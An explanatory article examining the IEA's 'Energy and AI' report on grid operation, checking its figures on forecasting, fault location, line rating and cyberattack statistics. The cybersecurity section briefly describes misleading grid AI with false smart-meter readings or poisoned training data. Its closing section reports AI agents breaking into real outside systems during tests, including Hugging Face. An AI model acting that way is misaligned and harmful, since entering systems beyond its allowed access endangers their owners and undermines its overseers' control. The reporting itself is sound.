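# The International Energy Agency's assessment of AI in running power grids

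## The IEA, its report, and how a power grid is run

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that collects energy data, publishes projections and advises governments on energy policy. Its April 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, covers the electricity that artificial intelligence consumes, mostly in data centres, and the uses of AI in the energy system, including running power grids. The IEA holds that AI can help grid companies balance supply and demand, find faults and carry more power over existing lines, and that the energy sector has been slow to adopt it.

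Oil-importing industrial countries founded the agency in November 1974, after the first oil crisis. Its mandate, according to the IEA's *Status of Power System Transformation 2017* (2017), was to organise a collective response to disruptions in oil supply and to provide research and analysis. Each member must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of its net imports, but there is no comparable obligation for grids. The IEA cannot license products, issue fines, or order a grid company to install or switch off software. Those powers lie with governments and their regulators.

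When the report came out, the IEA had an audience of 32 member countries and 13 association countries. The association countries, which include China and India, cooperate with the agency without full membership. The IEA also works through summits. According to its programme of activities for 2025-2026, it co-hosted meetings of industry and government with Canada's G7 presidency to help prepare a G7 workplan on AI and energy. Member countries have some influence over the agency's work, and the same programme makes any wider analysis of AI and cybersecurity "subject to the views of IEA Member countries".

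### How a power grid is run

A grid operator is a company that runs a power network. A transmission system operator runs the high-voltage part, which moves power over long distances, and a distribution system operator runs the local part that reaches homes and most businesses.

The wires store almost no energy, so production has to equal consumption at every moment. Keeping them equal is called balancing, and operators monitor it through the grid's frequency, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When consumption exceeds production, the spinning generators cover the shortfall with energy from their own rotation, which slows them and lowers the frequency. A surplus raises the frequency. If it strays too far, protective equipment disconnects power plants or customers, and in a bad case one disconnection leads to the next until a region loses power. Markets do most of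 the matching in advance, through trading a day ahead, within the day and close to real time. In November 2025 the IEA found that these short-term markets still coordinate supply effectively, according to Energi Media's *Electricity Markets Must Evolve, IEA Warns* (2026). The operator corrects the remaining mismatch with reserves, which are plants, batteries or large consumers that can change their output or demand within seconds or minutes.

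Each power line can safely carry only so much current, so a grid can be in trouble even when supply and demand balance. Current heats the metal, which expands, and the line sags towards trees and the ground. Operators have traditionally used a static line rating, a fixed limit on current set for unfavourable weather such as a hot day without wind. On most days the air cools the line better than that, so it could safely carry more. Dynamic line rating recalculates the limit from measured or forecast weather and line conditions. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Smarter controls could make room for 330 GW on existing power grids* that the recalculated limit can also be lower than the static one. Spare capacity on a line is also of little use if the transformer at its end is already at capacity.

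Power also spreads over all parallel routes according to their electrical properties, whatever the buyer and seller agreed. To relieve a congested line, an operator therefore has to act elsewhere, by switching other parts of the network or by turning one power plant down and another up beyond the bottleneck. Turning down a wind or solar plant in this way is called curtailment. Such congestion cost 12 billion dollars in the United States and 4.3 billion euros in the European Union in 2024, according to IEA figures cited in Topbaş (2026), *Mevcut elektrik şebekelerinde dijitalleşmeyle 330 GW'lık kapasite açılabilir*, a report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

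Grid operators also have to deal with faults, such as short circuits caused by lightning or fallen trees. Automatic relays cut off the damaged section in a fraction of a second, and the power it was carrying moves at once to neighbouring lines. Transmission operators keep enough margin that the loss of any single line or plant will not overload the rest, so some of the capacity that looks idle is there for faults. On local networks, finding the damage is often the slow part of restoring power. Interruptions are usually measured by the system average interruption duration index (SAIDI), which is the total customer-minutes without power divided by the number of customers served. A fault that leaves 2,000 customers without power for 90 minutes, on a network of 100,000, adds 180,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1.8 minutes to the year's SAIDI. Finding the fault half an hour sooner would reduce that to 1.2 minutes.

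The control room receives measurements from substations every few seconds, but many points of the network have no sensor, especially on local grids. Software infers the voltages and flows at those points from the measured ones, a process called state estimation. Other programs simulate what would happen if a particular line or plant failed, and the staff decide what to switch, which reserves to call and whom to curtail. Real-time operation refers to decisions of this kind, taken within seconds to hours. They are carried out through operational technology, the computers and controllers that act on physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. A bad command to a circuit breaker takes effect immediately, whereas somebody has time to notice a bad demand forecast on an office computer.

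Wind and solar power make nearly every part of running a grid harder. Their output follows the weather, so accurate forecasts matter more. Wind and solar farms are often far from customers, which adds load to long transmission lines. Rooftop panels feed power into local networks, which are designed to carry it in only one direction and have the fewest sensors. Wind and solar plants also connect through electronics instead of heavy generators tied directly to the grid's frequency, so the frequency changes faster after a disturbance. Batteries can correct it very quickly and are among the best balancing tools. But each battery also gives the operator one more thing to predict, because it can switch instantly between consuming and producing power when the price changes, and it can run empty. The IEA describes a growing number of elements to manage in both supply and demand. It expects the number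 of network-connected automation devices alone to double between 2024 and 2030.

A disturbance on the grid can also prompt a large data centre to switch to its backup supply. The grid then loses a large load all at once, which causes a second disturbance, and the effect is worse if several data centres switch together. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, has documented a case of simultaneous load loss after a fault on one transmission line.

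Building more lines would ease much of the congestion, but it is slow. In *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link*, a statement on a 2023 grid study, the IEA said that new grid infrastructure usually takes 5 to 15 years. Citing the agency's figures, Topbaş reports that at least 1,700 gigawatts (GW) of advanced-stage renewable projects and 600 GW of large batteries were waiting for a connection in 2025. These delays have led to interest in software that lets existing lines carry more power.

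### Who made *Energy and AI*

The report is one of a series of special reports that accompany the World Energy Outlook, the IEA's flagship annual report. Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh were its lead authors and coordinators, under Laura Cozzi, the agency's director for sustainability, technology and outlooks. Grids are a small part of the report. The chapter on AI in today's energy system has two subsections on power system operations and electricity networks, which run to about seven pages. The chapter also covers oil fields, mines, power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings. Later passages on resilience, barriers and energy security return to grids.

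The IEA consulted outsiders at two events in December 2024. On 4 December it held a technical forum for experts from government, industry and universities. The next day it held a roundtable for senior decision-makers from government, technology companies and the energy industry. It thanks six companies by name for contributions: Google and Microsoft, the Spanish utility Iberdrola, the Indian renewable power producer ReNew, and the equipment makers Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy.

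It also names 56 peer reviewers. They include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and oil companies such as Chevron and TotalEnergies, as well as academics such as Priya Donti of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who works on machine learning for power grids. Only two come from companies whose main business is running a high-voltage grid: TenneT, in the Netherlands and Germany, and ČEPS, in the Czech Republic. Few of the reviewers, then, would have to answer for a mistake in a control room. It makes sense to consult firms that build AI tools, because they know what the tools can do, but many of them also stand to gain if grid companies buy more AI.

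In routine disclaimers, the IEA gives no warranty that the report is complete or accurate, and says it reflects the views of the IEA Secretariat, the agency's own staff, and not necessarily those of individual member countries or of any funder or collaborator. The report is therefore not proof that 32 governments want AI in their control rooms.

In its launch statement, *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, the IEA advised countries that want to benefit from AI to invest faster in power generation and grids, make data centres more efficient and flexible, and get policymakers, technology firms and energy companies to talk to each other. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, called AI "a tool, potentially an incredibly powerful one", and said its use was up to societies, governments and companies.

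### The Widespread Adoption Case

The large estimates of AI's benefits come from the Widespread Adoption Case, a scenario for 2035 that the IEA built for this report. Spencer and Singh's team acknowledge that gains in reliability and resilience, which are much of what a grid operator wants, are hard to quantify beyond individual case studies, and that it is hard to predict which AI applications will emerge. They therefore start with existing applications and scale up the results of real-world case studies to the whole sector.

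The IEA gives no formula, but its method amounts to multiplying the gain from a case study of one plant, line or building by the share of the sector that could be using the same tool in 2035. To estimate that share, the IEA assumes that many of today's barriers will be gone, such as the shortage of data and the lack of common standards that would let equipment from different makers work together. It keeps some structural limits that it considers insurmountable, and it varies adoption by region according to the digital infrastructure available. For electricity, the results include 175 GW of additional transmission capacity and savings of up to 110 billion dollars a year in power plants.

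Both factors can mislead. Companies tend to publish the pilots that worked, and to run pilots where conditions are good. If a tool saves 10% at the published sites but would save only 5% at an average one, the estimated sector total will be twice too high, even if the IEA has estimated adoption accurately. The same chapter includes an example of such evidence from oil exploration. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, announced its own figure of a 70% improvement in the accuracy of its seismic processing from a 90-day trial of an AI agent.

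The IEA deliberately excludes rebound effects from the case. These are the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. Excluding them probably matters less for grids than for transport, since the point of freeing capacity on a line is to carry more power. The IEA also excludes what it calls "futuristic applications", because it says their impacts are unknown.

The IEA calls the case "an ambitious pathway for the uptake of existing AI applications" and warns that, without regulatory changes and incentives, the present barriers will continue to prevent widespread adoption. The result depends on that adoption, and the IEA does not estimate how likely it is. The agency's topic page *Artificial intelligence* repeats the figures of 110 billion dollars and 175 GW and states that they depend on wide adoption, but it omits the year 2035.

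The restriction to existing applications matters most for AI agents, which are systems built on language models that plan and carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. The case studies in a report published in April 2025 date from early that year at the latest, and agents have advanced greatly since. The IEA's follow-up report of April 2026, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), describes AI's capabilities as improving quickly and agentic tasks as increasingly popular. That passage is about electricity use, however, because such tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

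The Widespread Adoption Case may well understate what AI could do by 2035, because it holds the technology fixed at a time when agents were weak. For the same reason, it provides no evidence on whether an agent could safely act on live equipment. The IEA does list "automation and autonomy" among the categories of AI application, defined as tools that "remove significant elements of human interaction", and marks it as relevant to grids, but this doesn't show that such a system has been tested. Better models also wouldn't remove all the barriers that the case assumes away, such as a lack of sensors at substations.

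### The later publications

In June 2025 the IEA opened its Energy and AI Observatory, an online data platform whose case studies come from partners in the energy and technology industries. A study of electricity market design followed in November 2025. *Electricity 2026*, the yearly report on power systems and markets, came out on 6 February 2026, according to Energi Media's *Global Electricity Demand to Surge Through 2030* (2026). *Key Questions on Energy and AI* came out in April, with the same two lead authors and the same disclaimer. The publication that deals most directly with running grids is *Modernising Grids in the Age of Electricity* (2026), which includes a survey of grid operators on their use of AI. Nordqvist dates it to 21 September 2026, which is consistent with Topbaş's account, published two days later.

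## What the IEA says AI can do for a grid

*Energy and AI* describes four uses of AI in the real-time operation of grids: forecasting supply and demand, finding faults, estimating voltages where there are no sensors, and letting lines carry more power when the weather allows. Unlike chatbots, the models that optimise power grids are often small and learn from data on one specific task, as Spencer and Singh explain in their 2026 follow-up. Many commercial tools in the energy sector still use older kinds of machine learning.

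### Forecasting for balancing

Many power plants need hours to start, so an operator has to decide in advance which plants and reserves to have ready. A forecasting model predicts wind and solar output and electricity demand for each coming interval of, say, 15 minutes. It uses weather forecasts, satellite images of clouds, recent output from wind and solar farms, and past consumption, and it has learned from several years of such data how weather and time of day relate to output and demand. The operator subtracts the expected wind and solar power from the expected demand to see how much other plants and batteries must supply. The operator then sets the size of the reserve based on how wrong the forecast could be.

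According to the IEA's survey of grid operators, RTE in France and Elia in Belgium use AI to forecast imbalances between supply and demand in real time. If an operator knows half an hour ahead that the grid will be short of power, it can call on a slow, cheap reserve and keep the fast ones for surprises. Automatic frequency control still has to deal with the last few seconds. The IEA concedes that traditional frequency control may still work on a more complex grid, but argues that it would not make full use of batteries and the fast electronics in wind and solar plants.

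In Britain, AI improved solar forecasts for up to eight hours ahead at National Grid ESO, then the system operator. The IEA calls the improvement significant but gives no figure. Solar power is especially hard to handle there because many panels sit on roofs behind household meters. Control room staff see their output only as lower demand, so a bank of clouds looks like a sudden rise in consumption.

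The IEA does give a figure for wind: forecasts by Google DeepMind raised the financial value of wind energy by as much as 20%. That figure is the developer's own, from 2019, and it measures the value of the power rather than how much reserve the grid needed. A case from Chile is more relevant to grid operators. Spencer and Singh report that a forecasting model there, up to 15% more accurate than the previous industry standard, led to better grid management and less curtailment of wind. If "15% more accurate" means that the error shrinks by 15%, a forecast that used to be wrong by 100 megawatts (MW) is now wrong by 85. But operators hold reserves for the worst hours, so a model with a much lower average error can still save little reserve if it misses the arrival of a storm front. Models that learn from the past are weakest in unusual weather.

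The IEA also published a collection of case studies with India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology for the 2026 AI Impact Summit. One covers a platform that forecasts the output of individual solar plants in India. The platform helped the plants' owners reduce the penalties they pay for inaccurate forecasts, though Spencer and Singh don't say by how much. The grid probably benefits less than the owners do, because errors at different plants partly cancel out in the total that the control room has to manage.

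AI can adjust demand as well as predict it. A platform in eight European countries automatically manages more than 1.5 million heating, ventilation and air-conditioning devices in 250,000 buildings. Spencer and Singh say this has made 2 GW of demand response available. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per device, roughly what a small electric heater draws. The 2 GW is therefore probably what the platform could switch off when nearly every device is running, and on a mild day it could switch off much less.

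The IEA calculates that reducing curtailment by one percentage point worldwide in 2035 would save about 28 million tonnes of coal equivalent and 14 billion cubic metres of gas. It does not estimate how many percentage points better forecasts would deliver. When power is curtailed because a line is full, even a perfect forecast helps only if a battery or a flexible customer on the same side of the bottleneck as the generator can take the power.

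### Finding faults

Relays and line sensors record the changes in current and voltage that a short circuit causes, and some smart meters send a last message when they lose power. Software has long been able to estimate the electrical distance to a fault from measurements at the substation, but local networks branch, so one distance can fit several places. A model trained on past or simulated faults can combine the recordings with the messages from sensors and meters to rank the likely places. The operator sends a crew to the most likely one. If the network has a second route for power, the operator also opens the switches on either side of the damage and reconnects everyone outside that section.

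The method works badly where there are few sensors. It also works badly when a broken wire lies on dry ground, because the wire may draw no more current than an ordinary customer. In a big storm, there may be dozens of faults and only a few crews, so locating every fault does not get them repaired much sooner.

The IEA claims that AI-based fault detection shortens outages by 30-50%. The figure appears in its table of network applications, next to the example of a distribution system operator that detects a fault within seconds and locates it to within 100 metres. In the table, the IEA doesn't name the operator or cite a study for the percentage. It repeats the range in its executive summary, again without a source.

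Whether the range is plausible depends on how much of an outage is spent finding the fault. Suppose a crew needs 40 minutes to find a fault and 60 to repair it. If AI reduces the search to 5 minutes, the outage falls from 100 minutes to 65, a cut of 35%. But if the search takes 20 minutes and the repair 180, even finding the fault instantly would shorten the 200-minute outage by only 10%. The IEA also reports that satellites and sensors with AI can detect incidents in energy infrastructure 500 times faster than traditional ground-based methods, but customers in the second example would still wait three hours for the repair.

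The effect on SAIDI depends on the mix of faults. If a network of 100,000 customers has 50 faults a year, each cutting off 2,000 customers, and half the faults are of the first kind and half of the second, SAIDI is 150 minutes. Cutting every search to 5 minutes lowers it to 125 minutes, an improvement of 17%.

This arithmetic assumes that everyone waits for the repair, which is too pessimistic for many networks. If the operator can reconnect 90% of customers as soon as it locates the fault, the average outage in the second case is 38 minutes, because only the remaining 10% wait the full 200. A 5-minute search cuts the average to 23 minutes, or by 39%. So the IEA's range is achievable on networks with second routes and remote-controlled switches, but unlikely on a rural line with neither. A company that installs the switches and the AI together will also find it hard to tell which shortened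 the outages.

The same row of the table lists a better SAIFI as a benefit of fault location. SAIFI, the system average interruption frequency index, measures how often customers lose power. Finding faults faster doesn't make them less frequent, so fault location improves SAIFI only if the system detects failing equipment before it breaks, or reconnects customers so quickly that the interruption is too short to count.

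### Estimating voltages and acting on the estimate

State estimation starts from a model of the network and whatever measurements exist. In its classical form, the software looks for the set of voltages x that minimises

Σ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

where zᵢ is a measured value, hᵢ(x) is what that instrument would read if the voltages were x, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. Accurate instruments therefore count for more. On the high-voltage grid there are more measurements than unknowns, so a faulty sensor stands out because it disagrees with the rest. On a local network there are usually fewer, and the software has to fill the gaps with guesses about what each street is consuming. A machine-learning model can improve those guesses with smart-meter histories, or it can skip the equations and go directly from a few measurements to an estimate of every voltage.

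Skipping the equations is faster, but the answer may not be physically possible. The IEA warns that AI systems often disregard physical laws, and says physically constrained AI still needs work. One remedy is to put the estimate back into the network equations and reject it if the flows don't add up. This won't catch an error in the network model itself, such as a record that shows a switch as open after a crew has closed it.

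In the IEA's example, AI does more than estimate voltages. It monitors them across a distribution network and automatically adjusts transformer taps, the settings that raise or lower the voltage a transformer delivers. Simple controllers have done this for decades, but they respond to a voltage measured nearby. The AI system would respond to voltages inferred at places without measurements, so small errors would matter. In Europe, the voltage at a customer's socket should normally stay below 253 volts. Suppose the system infers 245 volts at the end of a sunny street and raises the tap by 2.5% to help another street where the voltage is low. The predicted voltage on the sunny street is then 251 volts. But if the true starting voltage was 248, because rooftop panels were producing more than estimated, the street ends up at 254 volts, above the limit.

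The IEA says AI can make a grid more stable, allow smaller safety margins, create more room for rooftop solar and reduce manual work. It gives no percentage for any of these benefits, and its example includes no named operator or measured result.

### How much a line can carry

Dynamic line rating rests on a heat balance. Current heats a conductor in proportion to its resistance and to the square of the current, and sunshine heats it further. Wind and air carry heat away (convection), and the metal also radiates some. The highest safe current is the one at which heating and cooling balance exactly at the conductor's maximum permitted temperature:

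I = √((q_c + q_r − q_s) / R)

Here q_c is convective cooling, q_r is radiative cooling and q_s is solar heating, all in watts per metre of line, and R is the resistance per metre at that temperature. For example, a line with 80 watts of convective cooling, 40 of radiative cooling and 20 of solar heating per metre has a net cooling of 100 watts per metre. If its resistance is 0.0001 ohms per metre, its limit is 1,000 amperes. If a stronger wind raises convective cooling to 130 watts per metre, net cooling rises to 150 watts per metre and the limit to about 1,225 amperes.

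The current a line can carry rises with the square root of net cooling, so 50% more cooling gives only 22% more current. The IEA states that lines can typically carry 20-30% more than their fixed rating for around 90% of the year. This requires 44-69% more net cooling than the fixed rating assumes (1.2² = 1.44 and 1.3² = 1.69), which is realistic because fixed ratings typically assume very little wind. The remaining 10% of the year may include hot, still afternoons when air conditioning pushes demand to its peak. The method suits wind power better, because the wind that turns the turbines often cools the lines as well.

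The hottest stretch of a power line limits the capacity of the whole line. Readings from a weather station on a ridge will overstate the capacity of a line that also crosses a sheltered valley, and if the operator relies on them, the conductor in the valley may sag too low. The IEA therefore considers real-time monitoring crucial.

### Who gets the credit for 175 GW

None of this requires AI. Sensors measure the weather or the temperature and sag of the conductor, and the formula calculates the rating from those measurements. In the passage where it derives its figure, the IEA acknowledges that line rating "does not necessarily rely on AI" and that grid companies around the world have already tested and installed it. AI can estimate ratings for stretches without a sensor and forecast the next day's ratings, which is useful because markets schedule most power a day ahead. The IEA instead emphasises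 that AI can help operators decide whether to use the extra capacity, curtail renewables or build a new line. Such decisions can make the capacity more valuable without increasing it.

The IEA gives AI more of the credit each time it restates an estimate of how much transmission capacity line rating could activate, although the calculation has not changed. The original estimate is 115-175 GW worldwide, at a fraction of the 35-52 billion dollars that equivalent new lines would cost. The IEA's executive summary omits the lower figure and credits up to 175 GW to "remote sensors and AI-based management". The IEA's web chapter *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* also omits the sensors, and says up to 175 GW could be unlocked "with the use of AI". The IEA's topic page leaves out the "up to".

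The IEA does not show how it arrived at the range, but it probably applied the 20-30% gain from the heat balance to about 580 GW of existing lines. If 115 GW is a 20% gain, the lines carry 575 GW today, and if 175 GW is a 30% gain, they carry 583 GW. If the IEA did calculate the range this way, sensors and a formula could provide the full 175 GW without AI.

The total can also overstate how much more power customers can receive. If power has to pass through two lines in a row and each gains 200 MW, the sum is 400 MW, but only 200 MW more can reach the customer. The IEA points out that 175 GW is more than the growth in data centre load up to 2030, but the freed capacity could serve that load only where the freed lines connect spare generation with new data centres.

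The case for line rating itself is strong. RTE estimates that it would get the maximum benefit from equipping only 20 of its transmission lines, because bottlenecks are concentrated in a few places. Equipment typically costs a few hundred thousand dollars per line. In Pennsylvania, PPL Electric Utilities avoided 65 million dollars of congestion costs on a single line in one year, on the order of a hundred times the typical equipment cost. Arva, a Norwegian distribution company, saved 30 million euros by using line rating to connect a wind farm without upgrading the line, according to Heimdall Power, which supplied the system. The IEA doesn't attribute any of these savings to AI. If RTE's estimate holds elsewhere, lines like the one in Pennsylvania are rare, and a global total in gigawatts is a poor guide to how much money line rating would save.

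### Longer-lived equipment and a misplaced number

Outside real-time operation, the IEA expects AI to make grid equipment last longer. Image recognition can spot trees growing towards a line, and models that learn from sensor data can detect signs that a transformer is failing. Such predictive software already covers more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers in the United States. Spencer and Singh say it has significantly reduced outages, but their source is the vendor, C3.ai, and they give no number.

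*Energy and AI* says that if lines lasted two years longer, this would defer the construction of over 3,000 km of new lines by 2035 and reduce cumulative grid investment by 300 billion dollars. That is about 100 million dollars per kilometre, while an overhead high-voltage line usually costs a few million per kilometre at most. Part of the gap might arise because the money also covers substations, transformers and local networks, while the length covers only some of the lines.

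A slip in the units seems more likely. The IEA's 2023 grid study put the length of the world's grids at roughly 80 million km. If lines last about 50 years, about 1.6 million km need replacing each year, and two more years of life would defer the replacement of about 3.2 million km. The IEA may well have meant 3,000 *thousand* km, which would bring the cost down to 100,000 dollars per km, a believable figure because most of the world's grid consists of cheap local lines. The IEA's public list of corrections, *Corrigenda*, had no entry for the report in mid-June 2026, though it had one for the related *Energy and AI in East Asia*.

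Correcting the length would make $300 billion a plausible value for two extra years, but the two years would still be an assumption, not evidence of what AI can do. Much of the saving is spending postponed until after 2035, when the lines will need replacing.

The IEA's largest figure for electricity, savings of up to 110 billion dollars a year in power plants, has a similar problem. About 40 billion of it comes from a 10% cut in operating and maintenance costs, but the stated assumptions imply a cut of only 6%. They are a 5% saving on fixed costs, which make up 80% of the total, and a 10% saving on variable costs, which make up the other 20% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%). On the same cost base, a 6% cut would save about 24 billion dollars.

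Spencer and Singh's 2026 follow-up returns to the benefits of AI for the energy sector but does not repeat the figures of 30-50%, 175 GW or 300 billion dollars. Its only sector-wide estimate is that existing AI applications in transport, industry and buildings could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's present energy consumption. Spencer and Singh want the potential of AI "kept in perspective", and write that most successes so far have been individual case studies rather than system-wide deployments.

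## Cyberattacks on the grid and the evidence that AI makes them worse

The forecasting, fault-finding and voltage tools that the IEA recommends all need data from connected devices, and each connection gives an attacker another possible way in. In Box 5.1 of *Energy and AI*, about a page of text and a chart, the IEA argues that the energy sector has become more vulnerable as it has become more electrified, digitalised and connected, and that old IT, automation, cloud computing and outside vendors with poor security add to the problem. Grid equipment often stays in service for decades, and many older controllers execute any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it, because their designers never expected them to be on a wider network. Vendors often keep remote access to the equipment they maintain, so someone who breaks into one vendor may be able to reach many grid companies.

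The IEA calls AI a "force multiplier in both directions". It can help attackers automate attacks and evade detection, and help defenders spot threats in real time, respond automatically and catch phishing messages, which trick staff into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

### Attackers' AI, the grid's connections and the grid's own AI

Box 5.1 has only a few sentences on attackers who use AI, and more on digitalisation and past attacks. Avoiding AI does not protect a grid operator from attackers who use it.

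An operator takes on extra risk when it connects more equipment in order to use AI. In 2020 the IEA warned that connected devices, small generators and electric vehicles were creating more openings for attack, and that a successful attack could damage equipment and disrupt service widely. Someone who took over the European platform that manages 1.5 million heating and cooling devices might be able to switch as much as 2 GW on or off at once. The continental European grid keeps fast reserves for a sudden imbalance of 3 GW, so it should withstand an attack on one such platform, but perhaps not simultaneous attacks on two. The IEA acknowledges in *Energy and AI* that the connectivity behind AI can create security problems, but it doesn't estimate how much of the exposure is due to AI. Much of it would arise anyway, since solar panels, batteries and car chargers go online for other reasons.

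Box 5.1 does not cover attacks on the grid's own AI. An attacker could mislead an AI system without breaking into it. If a tool adjusts transformer taps according to inferred voltages, false smart-meter readings could cause it to raise a street's voltage above the legal limit. State estimation catches a faulty sensor because its readings conflict with the others, but false readings that agree with each other may go undetected. An attacker could also tamper with a model's training data, and the operator might not notice for months. Models can also fail without an attack, for example in unusual weather. The IEA warns elsewhere that AI can disregard physical laws, but it treats this as a technical limitation. Control-room staff may find it hard to tell whether a model has been manipulated or is simply wrong.

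### Nine attacks an hour

In its launch statement, the IEA said that cyberattacks on energy utilities had tripled in four years and "become more sophisticated because of AI". The tripling is based on figures from Check Point, a company that sells security products. By its count, a typical gas or electricity utility faced over 1,500 attacks a week in 2024. The Manila Times' *New era of emerging technologies, landscape for cybercriminals* (2024), published before the year ended, gives the number as 1,514. The IEA cites its own 2023 commentary for the starting figure. World Economic Forum's *Is the energy sector prepared for cyber breaches?* uses that commentary's numbers, which are 499 attacks a week in 2020 and 1,101 in 2022 for power, gas and water utilities together. The arithmetic is right, since 1,514 is 3.03 times 499.

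The count of nine attacks an hour per utility consists largely of failed attempts. According to Check Point's *A Closer Look at Q3 2024*, the statistics cover attacks that the company's own products prevented, using data from 150,000 networks and millions of devices. They leave out any intrusion that the products missed. If a criminal sends the same infected attachment to 500 employees, the products may record hundreds of attacks, while a spy who logs in with one stolen password may not appear at all. The count can also rise because customers install more of the products or because the products get better at detecting attacks. Check Point uses more than 50 AI-powered engines, so defenders' use of AI could account for some of the increase.

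Attack counts are also hard to compare from year to year. Check Point reported an average of 1,168 weekly attacks across all industries for 2022, then 1,158 for 2023. It called this a 1% increase, so it must have revised the 2022 figure. The IEA's chart *Average number of weekly cyberattacks per organisation in selected industries, 2020-2022* (2023) has no downloadable data, so it is difficult to check for similar revisions. Growth rates for a single industry also vary widely. In September 2024, Reuters' *Cyberattacks on US utilities surged 70% this year, says Check Point* (2024) reported a rise of nearly 70% over the same period of 2023, and noted that the attacks had not crippled any US utility. For the third quarter alone, Check Point put the increase at 234%.

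If the tripling is real, it isn't specific to energy. Check Point's *Cyber Attacks Increased 50% Year over Year* reports the 2021 increase, and the company's later reports give increases of 38% for 2022, 1% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Together, these amount to a threefold rise across all industries (1.50 × 1.38 × 1.01 × 1.44). Utilities had slightly fewer attacks than average in 2024, with 1,514 a week against about 1,670 for all industries (assuming the 2023 figure grew by 44%).

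The timing also doesn't fit AI well as an explanation. About 60% of the increase for utilities came between 2020 and 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. The Manila Times article reports growth of 37% for 2024, which implies about 1,105 attacks a week in 2023. That is about the same as in 2022, although 2023 was the first full year in which any attacker could use a capable chatbot. AI may have contributed to the rise in 2024, but Check Point's weekly averages don't separate AI-assisted attacks from others.

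University of Belgrade researchers found only 119 reported incidents affecting energy infrastructure worldwide from 2022 to 2024, according to pv magazine's *All 2022–2024 cyberattacks on energy infrastructure at a glance* (2026). By Check Point's count, an average utility faces that many attempted attacks in about 13 hours. The true number of successful intrusions is certainly higher, because companies fail to detect some and don't disclose others, as the IEA's *Cybersecurity* (2023) notes.

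Surveys of victims are also inconclusive. Sophos, another security vendor, found that ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, hit 67% of energy and utility organisations in both 2023 and 2024. Check Point evidently defines an attack differently, because in its 2023 data only 22% of organisations in education, the worst-affected industry, had faced even an attempted ransomware attack.

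### What Google found about attackers' use of AI

The IEA does not claim in Box 5.1 that AI caused the tripling, but the sentence in its launch statement is easy to read that way. The Azerbaijani news agency APA (2025) ran the headline "Cyberattacks on energy companies triple due to AI".

The IEA cites one source on attackers' use of AI, a 2025 Google publication that is evidently *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. Google's security analysts studied how government-backed groups from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia used its chatbot, Gemini. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers*, the groups used it to translate text, polish phishing messages and write code, and Google concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that the groups did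 not manage to find new techniques or vulnerabilities with it.

The IEA lists the uses that Google documented but leaves out how little the attackers gained from them. Google's findings support the claim that attackers use AI, but not that AI had made attacks on utilities more sophisticated by April 2025. Google may have underestimated the problem, since it can observe its own chatbot far better than a model that a hacking group runs on its own computers, but the IEA offers no other evidence.

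### Ukraine, Mumbai, the US pipeline and Poland

The IEA gives three examples of attacks on energy systems, all from before ChatGPT, and nobody has shown that AI played a part in any of them. In December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian distribution companies opened circuit breakers remotely. The IEA calls this the first known blackout caused by a cyberattack and says it affected 225,000 people. Investigators counted 225,000 customers, so the number of people was probably higher. Crews restored power within hours by closing the breakers by hand at the substations.

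The IEA also lists a malware attack that "led to blackouts" in Mumbai in 2020, citing a news report. The cause is disputed. Officials of the state of Maharashtra said in March 2021 that their cyber police had found signs of sabotage, but India's power minister, R. K. Singh, blamed human error. The security company Recorded Future had found China-linked malware in India's power sector, but said it could not confirm a connection with the blackout. The IEA should have described malware as a suspected cause.

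In 2021, criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies 40-45% of the fuel in the eastern United States. The ransomware hit the company's business computers, and the company itself stopped the pipeline. The company kept it shut for a week because it could not quickly determine how far the attack had reached, according to World Economic Forum (2025). A grid operator would have a harder choice, because it can't cut power to a region for a week while it checks its computers.

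On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a large heat and power plant and a manufacturer. According to CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, the distribution system operators lost communication with the farms, but the farms kept producing power. The attackers had exploited ordinary weaknesses such as default passwords. CERT Polska also suspected that a language model had helped write one of the data-wiping programs. If so, AI saved the attackers some programming, but better passwords would still have made the attack much harder.

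### AI and hacking in 2026

The Google findings that the IEA relied on soon became outdated. In November 2025, Google (2025) reported that attackers were deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In a post, Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence work, more cautiously described this as experimenting and noted that until January attackers had used Gemini mostly to be more productive. By the last quarter of 2025, attackers were increasingly using AI to scout targets, deceive staff and write malware more quickly, according to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

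AI models also became much better at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In June, a review by the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a less clear gain in the ability to find them. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had taken part. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

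These incidents prove that AI agents can break into real systems without a person directing each step, but not that an agent could black out a grid. Operators usually separate operational technology from the internet, and an intruder who reaches it still has to learn how that network works. In Ukraine, skilled attackers spent months on this. If AI reduces the work to days, many more groups could attempt such an attack, which is a stronger reason for concern than the number of attempts that security software blocks.

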